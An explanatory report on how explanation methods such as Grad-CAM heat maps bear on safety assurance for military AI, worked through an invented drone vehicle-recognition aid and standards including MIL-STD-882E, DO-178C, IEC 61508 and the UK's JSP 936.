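# Assurance evidence for explanation methods in fielded defence AI

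## What explanations are for in military AI

An explanation method gives a person an account of why an AI model produced an output or how the model works. Some methods colour the parts of a photograph that raised the score for a label. A language model can write out reasoning before it answers, and researchers also try to read the activity inside a network directly. Armed forces want such accounts because modern image-recognition networks label pictures using millions of learned numbers, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads source code. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began a programme on explainable AI in 2017. British policy has required since 2022 that the people concerned appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, as *Understanding for AI in UK Defence* sets out.

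An explanation is itself software output, so it can be wrong even when the model's label is right. It can also accurately describe how the model reached a wrong label.

A recognition aid for drone video might draw a box around each vehicle, label the vehicle military or civilian, and lay a heat map over the box, with the warmest colours on the pixels that counted most towards the label. An analyst then looks at the label and the heat map and accepts or rejects the label. Accepted labels go to people who plan patrols and strikes.

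### Faithful and unfaithful explanations

The heat map comes from an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input (here, each pixel) contributed to the output. It is also a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate technique produces it for a finished model. Grad-CAM, one of the most common such techniques for images, uses gradients, which measure how strongly the score for a label responds to small changes in the network's internal signals. It needs no change to the network's architecture, as *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) points out, so a contractor could add it to a vehicle recogniser that has been in use on aircraft for years.

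Other models are readable by design, meaning a person can follow how they reach an output. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor maker and a German research institute, describes a camp-protection system whose advice on countermeasures comes from rules that an engineer wrote before the mission. Object recognition is harder to make readable. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) attempts it for radar, describing each target through a physical model of how its parts scatter the beam. It criticises earlier designs that fed readable features into a network whose intermediate steps stayed opaque. A post hoc method uses a second computation to explain the model's own, so its explanation can be wrong about how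 the model reached its output. A fully readable model avoids this problem because its computation is the explanation.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the distinction in 2020, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Suppose the drone aid labels a truck military because of the churned mud around it. A heat map that highlights the truck's canvas cover would look sensible to an analyst but be unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the mud and look broken to the analyst. Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*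 (2026) warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of a language model can hide accidental correlations like the one between mud and military trucks.

### The vocabulary of assurance

How much an unfaithful heat map matters depends on which claims people use it to support. Safety engineers set out such claims in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. For the drone aid, the argument might be that analysts catch enough of the wrong labels over open farmland by day, and the evidence would include records of trials there. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines a safety case in much the same way, and defines counter-evidence as evidence that could refute a safety claim. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a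 guide from the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, tells assessors to look for negative evidence and adds that anyone who finds none probably has not looked hard enough.

The amount of evidence a case needs depends on its assurance level, which is set by the consequences of failure. Software that releases a missile has a higher level than software that sorts archive footage. Credit is what the case gains by relying on a piece of evidence, such as fewer other tests or a lower assessed risk. For example, a programme office gives heat maps credit if it cancels two of six flight trials because the heat maps highlighted the vehicles.

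An assurance case also applies only within the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions that its makers designed it for and have shown it works in. For a sensor that views vehicles from above, viewing angle is one of those conditions. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained radar recognisers at a single downward angle. They scored 83 to 89% at that angle, 58% on average at an angle 15 degrees away, and 26% at 45 degrees away.

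### Who relies on an explanation, and what a wrong one costs

EASA, the European Union's civil aviation regulator, divides the people who need explanations of an AI system into those who develop it, approve it, work with it or later analyse what it did. Military systems involve the same groups. EASA expects developers and investigators to want detail about how the model works internally, whereas crews need explanations that suit the operation and arrive in time to be useful.

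Developers use explanations to find defects, and the best-documented military case is in radar. MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten types of military vehicle, has been the main benchmark for target-recognition systems for more than 25 years, and networks now score about 99% on it. Heiligers and Huizing, whose work Shaya reviews, applied Grad-CAM to a network that scored 97.6% and found that for six of the ten vehicle types the network relied on clutter, the radar return from the ground around the vehicle.

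In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much networks rely on background clutter. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and ran the network on every combination of the three, with noise replacing the missing regions. They then computed each region's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of the average change in the correct class's score when that region is restored. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the largest clutter share. Accuracy on MSTAR could not have revealed this reliance on clutter, because the training and test images show similar ground.

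A developer can check such a suspicion without any explanation method. Shaya blanked out the central part of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, then trained and tested a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The ground alone is therefore often enough to identify the vehicle, but this test doesn't show how much a network given the whole image depends on the ground. Testing on new scenes is more informative about that. On a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network's accuracy fell from 96.8% on scenes like those in its training data to 22.8% on new scenes. A network given only the vehicles scored 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background had reduced accuracy there.

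If the heat maps had highlighted the hulls, a developer might have stopped looking and passed the defect on to the testers. A heat map that points to a fault the network does not have leads to some weeks of needless retraining. Developers are probably better placed to cope with a bad explanation than anyone else who relies on one, since they have the model, the data and the time to run the blanking test themselves.

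**Testers and certifiers** use heat maps as evidence in the assurance case. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, lists verification among the stages where explanations help, because they can identify the cause of a model's weaknesses. Testers may also be tempted to extrapolate from them. For example, a tester who has drone video from two valleys has to judge how the recogniser will perform in a third. Heat maps that fall squarely on the vehicles in both valleys suggest that it will work there too. If the maps are unfaithful, that inference fails, and the tester may have relied on it instead of running the trial that would have exposed the failure.

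The people who rely on the explanation at this stage include the safety auditor and the official who accepts the risk, both of whom may never look at a frame of video. A wrong explanation has more serious consequences for them than for a developer, because approval covers every copy of the system for as long as it flies. Dstl makes the general point that exposure to a risk grows with the number of systems in use and the time they spend operating. A mistaken approval affects every label the system produces, while an analyst's mistake affects only one. An unfaithful heat map can contribute to a mistaken approval by hiding counter-evidence that a faithful map would have shown the auditor.

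One use of explanations is to help operators decide whether to accept an output. A white paper by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB gives the example of a submarine whose periscope picks up a vessel. The classifier gives 28% to "training ship", which the paper treats as civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which is military. The officer opens a heat map for each label, made with RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the scores change. The patrol-boat map highlights the bow. The officer zooms in, sees a whaling harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat and dives to avoid a collision.

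The scenario is constructed around a picture selected for the purpose, so it illustrates the intended use but does not show how often explanations work this well. The officer used the heat map to see where to look, then relied on their own knowledge of harpoons to interpret what was there. If the military score had really come from the shape of the hull, the officer would have found an innocent reason for a score that had a different cause, and might do the same with a real patrol boat. The white paper identifies the stakes as harm to the submarine and harm to civilians. An operator has minutes at most to decide, and usually has no second method to compare.

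An explanation can also be faithful to the model without showing the operator that the model is wrong. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes a hypothetical system that flags violent movement in video of a marketplace. Sound recordings reveal rhythmic chanting, and someone who knows the region recognises a harmless dance. A heat map highlighting the flailing arms would have shown accurately what the model responded to, but the alarm would still have been false. The paper's list of stakeholders in explanations is longer than EASA's and includes people affected by a decision, such as the driver in the drone video, who suffers the consequences of a wrong label but never sees the heat map.

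**Investigators reconstructing an event.** In the submarine scenario, the software logs everything it displays and every click the officer makes, so reviewers can go through the episode later. After a strike on a civilian truck, an investigator would want to know why the aid labelled the truck military and what led the analyst to agree. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) gives examiners, its term for auditors and investigators, the similar tasks of finding out why people made particular decisions and how the machine-learning system influenced them. A stored heat map is good evidence of what the analyst saw, but it is evidence of why the aid produced the label only if it was faithful.

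The investigator has time to run other explanation methods, but needs the original frame and the same version of the model to do so. A log that contains only the coloured picture is not enough. A wrong explanation at this stage leads to the wrong remedy. The unit retrains its analysts, or disciplines one of them, while the fault in the recogniser remains in every other aid in service.

### The drone aid in numbers

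The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that 2% of the aid's labels are wrong, and that an analyst working without the heat map catches 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 labels, 200 are wrong, and the analyst catches 120 and misses 80, or 0.8% of all labels. In general, if *e* is the share of labels that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong labels that the analyst catches, the wrong labels that pass make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all labels.

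Because the heat map is post hoc, showing it to the analyst does not change *e*. It can only raise or lower *c*, the catch rate, and each ten-point change alters the number of uncaught wrong labels by 20 in 10,000. A developer who uses heat maps to find and repair a defect may lower *e* before the aid is fielded. A certifier who studies them changes only how confident anyone should be about both numbers. The 0.8% also combines civilian vehicles labelled military with military vehicles labelled civilian, although the two errors have very different consequences, and it leaves out correct labels that the analyst wrongly rejects.

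The contractor might offer the heat map as a reason to field the aid. The contractor could claim that analysts who have the heat map will catch more than 60% of the wrong labels, or that the heat map proves the labels depend on the vehicles and so justifies fewer trials. Either claim requires evidence about the heat map.

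## How safety standards tie evidence to the cost of failure

Safety standards require either a list of analyses and tests or a maximum failure rate for each assurance level, or tier. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets the tiers for the US armed forces and covers hardware and software from design to disposal. A US programme office that wanted to field the drone aid would have to assign it to one of these tiers before deciding what the heat maps could add.

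### MIL-STD-882E step by step

Engineers first identify hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. One hazard of the drone aid is labelling a civilian truck as military, and the mishap that could follow is a strike on that truck.

They then rate how severe the mishap could be. It is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least a day's work or cause a loss of $100,000 to $1 million, and anything less severe is negligible.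 The drone aid's mishap is catastrophic because it could kill someone.

For hardware, the next step is to estimate the mishap's probability and combine the two ratings into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The standard treats software differently because it describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and impossible to base on historical data. Records of other pumps show roughly how often a pump wears out, but a coding error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, so the running hours of other software reveal little about it.

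In place of probability, engineers rate the software control category, which reflects how directly the software controls the hazard and what else could stop a mishap:

- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls potentially hazardous hardware, and nothing can detect a failure and intervene in time.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or the software displays information on which an operator must immediately take a predetermined action.
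- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or it generates safety-critical information for critical decisions. Either way, redundant and independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition.
- Category 4, influential: the software generates safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap.
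- Category 5, no safety impact.

Severity and control category together give the software criticality index, which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
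| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum set of tasks for assessing the software's contribution to the system's risk. It also sets the risk level the programme must record if it does not complete those tasks.

| Index | Level-of-rigour tasks | Risk level if tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
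| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have assessed the software as not affecting safety | None |

A programme manager must either pay for any tasks left undone or prepare a formal risk assessment for an official with the authority to accept the risk. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also agree. A programme can therefore field an Index 1 system without any code analysis if the official accepts a High risk and the users' representative agrees.

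### The drone aid in the matrix

Suppose first that the aid only informs an analyst, who is free to reject its labels. Although the aid controls nothing, it does not qualify for category 4, because its information could lead to a death and is therefore safety-critical. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term MIL-STD-882E reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper from US Navy weapons centres, concludes that category 3 is the safest rating open to software that supplies safety-critical information and could cause a catastrophe by failing. That puts the aid at index 2.

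The contractor could still argue for category 4, since the matrix has a cell for influential software with catastrophic consequences. If the argument succeeded, the aid would move to index 3 and no longer require the design analysis.

Category 3 also requires several redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition. An analyst who looks at the same frame as the aid is one mechanism, and only partly independent, because the dust that caused the network's error may also mislead the analyst. A second sensor would help, as would a rule against planning a strike based on a single source. Without such checks, the aid fits none of the definitions neatly, and a cautious engineer would probably move it up to category 2 and index 1.

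The same network could instead be connected to a weapon, so that a military label starts an attack by an armed drone. The software is semi-autonomous if an independent mechanism has time to stop the attack, and autonomous otherwise. Both ratings give index 1 when someone could die. The list of tasks then includes code analysis, and skipping tasks means recording a High risk. The network still gets 2% of its labels wrong, on the figures assumed earlier, but the index rises because there are fewer safeguards to stop a wrong label from causing a death.

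Nagy and Sivapragasam found that a software function gets the same severity, control category and index at this stage whether it is learned by a neural network or written by hand.

### Levels for aircraft and industrial software

Civil aviation also ties evidence to consequences, in finer detail. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software since 2011, has five levels based on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a number of objectives the developer must show have been met, for example that each low-level requirement complies with the requirement above it. Some objectives require independence, meaning someone other than the author must check the work.

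| DO-178C level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect | 0 | 0 |

Level B has only two fewer objectives than level A, but twelve objectives no longer require independence, so the two levels differ mainly in who checks the work. The amount of work falls most between levels C and D. The task list in MIL-STD-882E's matrix has no comparable rule about who carries out each analysis.

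The quality of evidence matters as well as the quantity. Zietsman (*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026) explains that evidence under DO-178C has to support the specific objective the developer cites it for, and has to pass review by someone who did not produce it. Heat maps filed with a claim about recognition accuracy would not meet the first requirement unless someone showed how they bear on accuracy.

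IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level with a numerical target range for dangerous failures. A safety function might be closing a valve when pressure rises.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
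| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

### Required tasks and required failure rates

An auditor can confirm that a team has completed a design analysis as soon as the team submits its report, but a predicted failure rate can be confirmed only through long use or extensive testing.

The invented figures for the drone aid show how far apart the two requirements can be. Analysts missed 80 wrong labels in 10,000. If the aid labels 100 vehicles an hour, 0.8 wrong labels an hour reach the planners. If only one in a thousand of those leads to a strike on the wrong vehicle, the rate of such strikes is 8 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, 80 times the upper limit of the lowest safety integrity level. The aid's developers could still complete every task at index 2 of MIL-STD-882E, because those tasks set no maximum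 error rate.

However, IEC 61508 does not really apply its numbers to software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that engineers judge hardware by measured random failures, whereas software failures are systematic. The established practice for software is to apply more rigorous techniques as the integrity level rises. For software, then, IEC 61508 prescribes work, much as the other two standards do.

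If a standard requires a very low failure rate, demonstrating it by testing takes an enormous number of trials. Someone also has to decide which rate is tolerable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces the thresholds for today's defence systems to Cold War risk analyses, such as those for nuclear systems. Governments have not agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI.

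### The evidence for rigour, and the faults of matrices

Tiering assumes that software which has gone through more tasks fails less often. This is plausible, because analysing requirements can reveal a contradiction before anyone codes it, and analysing code can reveal a branch that no requirement explains. MIL-STD-882E likewise states that completing tasks raises confidence and reduces the number of contributors to hazards, but it cites no failure data. Khlaaf considers it well established that conventional software safety methods are effective.

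Direct evidence is harder to find. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reported a shortage of reliable data on software failures and on how well development methods work. Comparing tiers would not settle the matter either, because the software that receives the most rigour also tends to have the simplest design, the largest budget and a backup. Airliners have a very good record with software developed to DO-178C and its predecessor, but that record does not separate the effect of the 71 objectives from that of redundant computers and trained pilots.

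The Pentagon dropped the tasks in MIL-STD-882D, issued in 2000, which set out what a programme had to achieve but left the method open. A 2005 presentation to NDIA, the US defence industry's association, reported that people considered the standard too watered down, and drafts of MIL-STD-882E restored the tasks and the software matrix. This is evidence of what practitioners wanted, but it does not show that accidents rose after the tasks were dropped.

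Fixing the tasks in advance makes practical sense. A programme that has already agreed to analyse its recogniser's design will find it harder to drop the analysis when the schedule slips. Safety engineers are also scarce, and setting tasks by tier lets programmes assign them to the software that could kill someone.

All of this depends on classifying severity correctly. MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot command. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and counteract the problem. Crews on two flights could not regain control, and 346 people died. The drone aid's index 2 rests on a similar assumption, that an analyst will catch the wrong labels.

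Severity matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, as Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). In MIL-STD-882E's hardware matrix, a hazard with a two-in-a-million probability of destroying $10 million of equipment over the life of an item is catastrophic but remote. It is rated a Serious risk, though the expected loss is $20. A hazard with a nine-in-a-thousand probability of destroying $900,000 of equipment is marginal and occasional, so it is rated only a Medium risk, though the expected loss is $8,100.

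Much of the distortion comes from the width of the probability bands. "Remote" spans one in a million to one in a thousand. According to the presentation to NDIA, a committee had too few levels to go up by factors of ten, so it skipped three orders of magnitude. One in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed unattainable.

Risk labels also vary in meaning between offices. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement for a single test complex, maps a Serious risk under MIL-STD-882E to Medium in its local matrix.

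Cox's reversals cannot occur in their original form in the software matrix, because it contains no probabilities. But it still has coarse severity columns, in which one death and fifty deaths count the same. The boundaries between control categories are also sharp, so a word such as "immediately" can determine whether a whole analysis is required. The tasks are described so briefly that two contractors could both report a completed design analysis at index 2 after doing very different amounts of work. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises MIL-STD-882E for saying little about which mitigations suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing the detail from ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard.

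### Why learned models break the chain

The upper tiers assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. At level A of DO-178C, as Zietsman describes, engineers must be able to trace from system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code, and back. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome on its own. Nagy and Sivapragasam give such testing as an example of the code analysis at index 1 of MIL-STD-882E.

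One requirement might be that the drone aid must not label a civilian truck as military. In hand-written software, a reviewer could find and check the lines that choose between the two labels. A neural network produces the label using learned numbers called weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Reviewers could find no fault in the code that runs it and still not know whether the network meets the requirement, because the same code could run a network that sorts photographs of birds. Coverage testing adds little, because a single frame of video executes nearly every line. Testers can reach full coverage almost at once without learning how the network labels trucks in mud. Zietsman quotes European aviation researchers, who concluded that for such systems "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

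Safety engineers often attribute the difficulty to unpredictability. In *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, a 2024 paper from the US Army's Armaments Center and its research partners, Werner, Schumeg and colleagues say that MIL-STD-882E's rigour is meant to produce a fully deterministic end product. A vehicle recogniser with fixed weights is usually deterministic, because it gives the same label whenever it receives the same frame. Randomness enters during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) lists it, along with complexity, scale and lack of transparency, among the reasons engineers struggle to trace a trained model's weights back to its architecture and dataset. Training the drone aid twice on the same video could produce two networks that make different mistakes. Both would be deterministic in use, but nobody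 could trace either network's mistakes to a line of code.

In-depth safety testing, the task common to indices 1, 2 and 3, is also less effective. According to a Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, opacity, sensitivity to small changes in input and dependence on training data make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Rapid configuration changes add to the problem.

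Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a programme probably cannot complete the full tasks for a learned function at index 1. Testing every possible input would take too long, even for small systems. If the tasks are incomplete, MIL-STD-882E requires the programme to record a High risk and someone to accept it. The requirements at index 2 are less clear, and their questions for the Navy's ordnance safety office include what it means to analyse an architecture or a design when the developer has only a limited understanding of how the network works.

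Many autonomous systems fall into these upper tiers. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed practitioners, many of them in aerospace and defence. Of the 97 who answered, 45% rated their applications catastrophic or hazardous on DO-178C's scale.

A programme office in this position may hope to use an explanation method in place of the missing chain. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, reproduces a Naval Postgraduate School list of causes of AI accidents, which includes a lack of explainability.

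### Rigour tasks adapted for machine learning

US Navy and Army engineers have proposed replacements for the tasks that no longer work. Most of the replacements focus on the training data rather than the code.

Nagy and Sivapragasam use the example of a fictional programme in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, whom a neural network must recognise from the side. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The first step in their method is to decide whether a function is of an "AI type", meaning that its developers build it from approximated data or from a sample of the cases it will meet. If it is, the developers must justify the degree of autonomy and the use of AI where conventional code might do, and must document whether a person or a conventional device could check the output. Full rigour is not achievable at index 1, so Nagy and Sivapragasam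 regard lowering the software's safety significance as the most effective remedy until new analysis techniques appear.

*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) turns the approach into questions that a programme can write into a contract. The developer has to explain where the training data came from, whether they represent the conditions of use, and whether an outside body will review them and check the success rate. Nagy considers confidence in the training data the "Achilles heel" for anyone buying an AI system. The underlying scheme has fourteen level-of-rigour tasks across five stages (requirements, architecture, algorithm design, coding and testing). Between four and nine tasks apply at each stage, according to Nagy's slides for the same symposium.

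For the drone aid, an outside review of the training video might find that nearly all the military trucks were in churned mud and nearly all the civilian ones were on tarmac, which code analysis would never reveal. But many of the questions require an explanation and have no pass mark. It is reasonable to ask whether the training data is enough, but without a pass mark, a contractor can be expected to say it is.

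The Army proposals put more emphasis on measurement. Werner and colleagues recommend a safety score, which modifies accuracy by weighting each kind of outcome by its cost. A recogniser with two labels has four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong, and each outcome's weight is its cost divided by the sum of all four costs. They suggest basing the costs on the hazard severities in MIL-STD-882E. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the drone aid's 200 wrong labels consist of 50 civilian vehicles labelled military and 150 military vehicles labelled civilian. If each error of the first kind has a cost of 10 units and each of the second a cost of 1, the total is 650 units. With 150 errors of the first kind and 50 of the second, the total would be 1,550, but accuracy would still be 98%.

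The same project measured how far an input has to change before the model changes its answer. Its software searches for the nearest example in a different class, and can focus on pairs of classes that would be dangerous to confuse. A small distance between "civilian" and "military" would be a warning about the drone aid. The team demonstrated the search on a classifier of wilderness foliage.

It also searched for inputs that make a model violate a safety condition. The model was a neural network that steers one simulated car behind another. One search found manoeuvres by the lead car that ended in a collision, and another found a way to make the following car leave the road. A third found positions in which the network would turn wrongly, but the simulation could not reach them. Such a search gives definite counter-evidence when it finds a violation, but the value of a search that finds nothing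 depends on the quality of the search and the simulator.

*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel) describes a broader revision at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The command's safety office judged in 2024 that current requirements were probably not adapted to AI, and it is revising its rules for severity, control category and level of rigour. The office also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe actions by people or software even where no component has failed. That suits the drone aid, because an analyst may accept a wrong label from equipment that is working as designed.

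A joint civil aviation standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, had a target date of December 2026. According to Zietsman, it replaces complete requirements with a complete operational design domain, code tracing with tracing of data and models, and fixed behaviour with statistical limits on performance. An applicant who follows it would no longer have to account for individual weights, but would need much better evidence about the conditions of use.

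The military proposals remain largely untested. Code review has been in use for decades, although its effect on failure rates is poorly documented. No comparable record yet links training data reviews or safety scores to fewer accidents in the field.

### Which costs count

The severity table was written for accidents, and the drone aid's worst errors are not quite accidents. MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap by unintentional harm. A Pentagon definition reproduced by the U.S. Air Force describes an unplanned event and includes injury to people outside the department if the department's activities cause it. If a crew deliberately fires at a truck that the aid has wrongly labelled military and kills its civilian driver, the strike was planned but the civilian's death was not. An engineer who considers the driver's death would rate the mishap catastrophic, while one who considers the decision to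 fire could leave it out of the safety analysis and treat it as a matter for those who control targeting.

The Pentagon narrowed this gap on 27 September 2023, when it issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the change added a definition of civilian harm and named civilian-harm requirements among those a programme may have to identify. The definition covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and extends where practicable to the services and systems that civilian life depends on. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) connects the change to engineering support for targeting, including positive identification and AI tools.

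However, Hales's list of changes does not include the severity table, which underrates harms that are neither bodily nor expensive. Suppose a wrong label leads troops to impound a village's only water truck. DeLuca and Vega count loss of access to essential goods as an effect of civilian harm. But if the truck is worth $40,000 and nobody falls ill, the table classes the loss as negligible. The index is then 4 even for fully autonomous software, and the programme is required to do only safety testing.

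The opposite error, labelling a military vehicle as civilian, is no easier to place in the severity table. A patrol that relies on the label may drive into an ambush, and an engineer would have to decide whether deaths caused by the enemy count as a mishap. If the patrol only abandons its task, the result is mission failure, which the table does not cover unless someone is injured or something is damaged. Werner and colleagues point to a separate scheme that reliability engineers use for such cases, which grades aborted missions and the loss of essential and non-essential functions. Those grades do not affect the software criticality index.

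The table does not cover legal breaches either. The US Army reviews new systems for compliance with the law of armed conflict through a separate process, and British defence policy rates ethical risks on a separate scale. If a label contributed to an unlawful attack, an assessment under MIL-STD-882E would count only the resulting deaths and damage.

Programmes can adapt the table, since MIL-STD-882E allows tailored severity definitions with formal approval. Khlaaf cites an adaptation of the standard for language-model services that added severity categories for the harms those services can cause. A programme office could likewise add categories for misidentified targets. It would have to decide openly how many wrongly impounded trucks are as serious as one injury, which may partly explain why few offices would volunteer to do this.

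### The missing successor to MIL-STD-882E

In January 2021 the Air Force drafted a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, that was supposed to deal with AI. Its cover letter, which Green quotes, called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking", but the draft's own AI criticality matrix and index were still under development. *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (Schumeg, 2022) similarly listed a criticality index and level-of-rigour tasks for AI as work the Army still had to do.

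The Pentagon chartered a joint working group in September 2021 to consider whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. The group identified 31 outside candidates, found one worth a full evaluation and rejected it in December 2022, as Hales recounts. By October 2024 its technical team had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024) wrote in *MIL-STD-882E* that the next edition depended on the group's recommendation and a standards council's approval, and that a further edition, 882G, would follow in a later increment.

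No successor to *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) appears to have come into force. GlobalSpec's catalogue lists it as the most current version, and the Department of the Air Force still cited it in its supplement of 1 May 2026. A programme office that assesses the drone aid under this edition gets an index from the matrix and a set of tasks designed for hand-written code. Any tasks adapted for the neural network have to come from the contract or the relevant service's rules.

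## What defence rules require by way of explanation

A programme office that has worked out the drone aid's safety tasks must also follow rules for AI, several of which cover explanations. British, American and NATO policies all call for people to understand an AI system well enough for their part in building, approving or using it. But these provisions set no standard for explanations, so a contractor could probably comply with an unfaithful heat map or none at all.

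### How binding the British rules are

The main British rule is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. It applies to all the ministry's staff, and to suppliers through their contracts. The current version of Part 1, the directive, dates from November 2024. Its examples of software in scope include tools that recognise objects for surveillance and reconnaissance, so it covers the drone aid.

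The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice, which staff have to consider and apply as far as they can. For example, a project must identify the drone aid as AI-based. Explaining the aid's output is only a "should", so a project can leave out a heat map if it has considered one and found it impractical.

A project may tailor even a compulsory requirement that it cannot meet, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. A cover note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. The note advises teams that fall short to plan how they will comply. AI already in service, which could include the drone aid's recogniser, should align with the directive as far as possible.

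### Understanding a system without explaining its outputs

Paragraphs 59 to 65 deal with understanding, which the UK Ministry of Defence treats as a combination of transparency and explainability. The ministry acknowledges in paragraph 60 that explainability has limits. Designers and operators may know how a network learns and makes decisions in general, yet find it difficult or impossible to explain a particular decision in terms a person can follow. The ministry concludes that the system's performance is what matters, which makes testing critical. On this view, an official can judge the risk of using the drone aid without knowing why it labelled one particular truck military, but only if the tests are good enough to show how often the aid is wrong and over what kind of ground.

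The main compulsory step, in paragraph 61, is that a project must identify each group that interacts with the system or its development, and analyse those interactions to work out what level of understanding the group needs. For the drone aid, the project might find that analysts need to recognise scenes where the aid does badly, planners need its error rates, and maintainers need to know which cameras it works with. A heat map might help the analysts, but written guidance and training could meet all three needs.

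Most of what follows from the analysis is advisory. Explanations should suit each group, and project teams should give each group a way to reach the right level of understanding throughout the system's life. Project teams should also understand how the AI behaves when it interacts with other systems.

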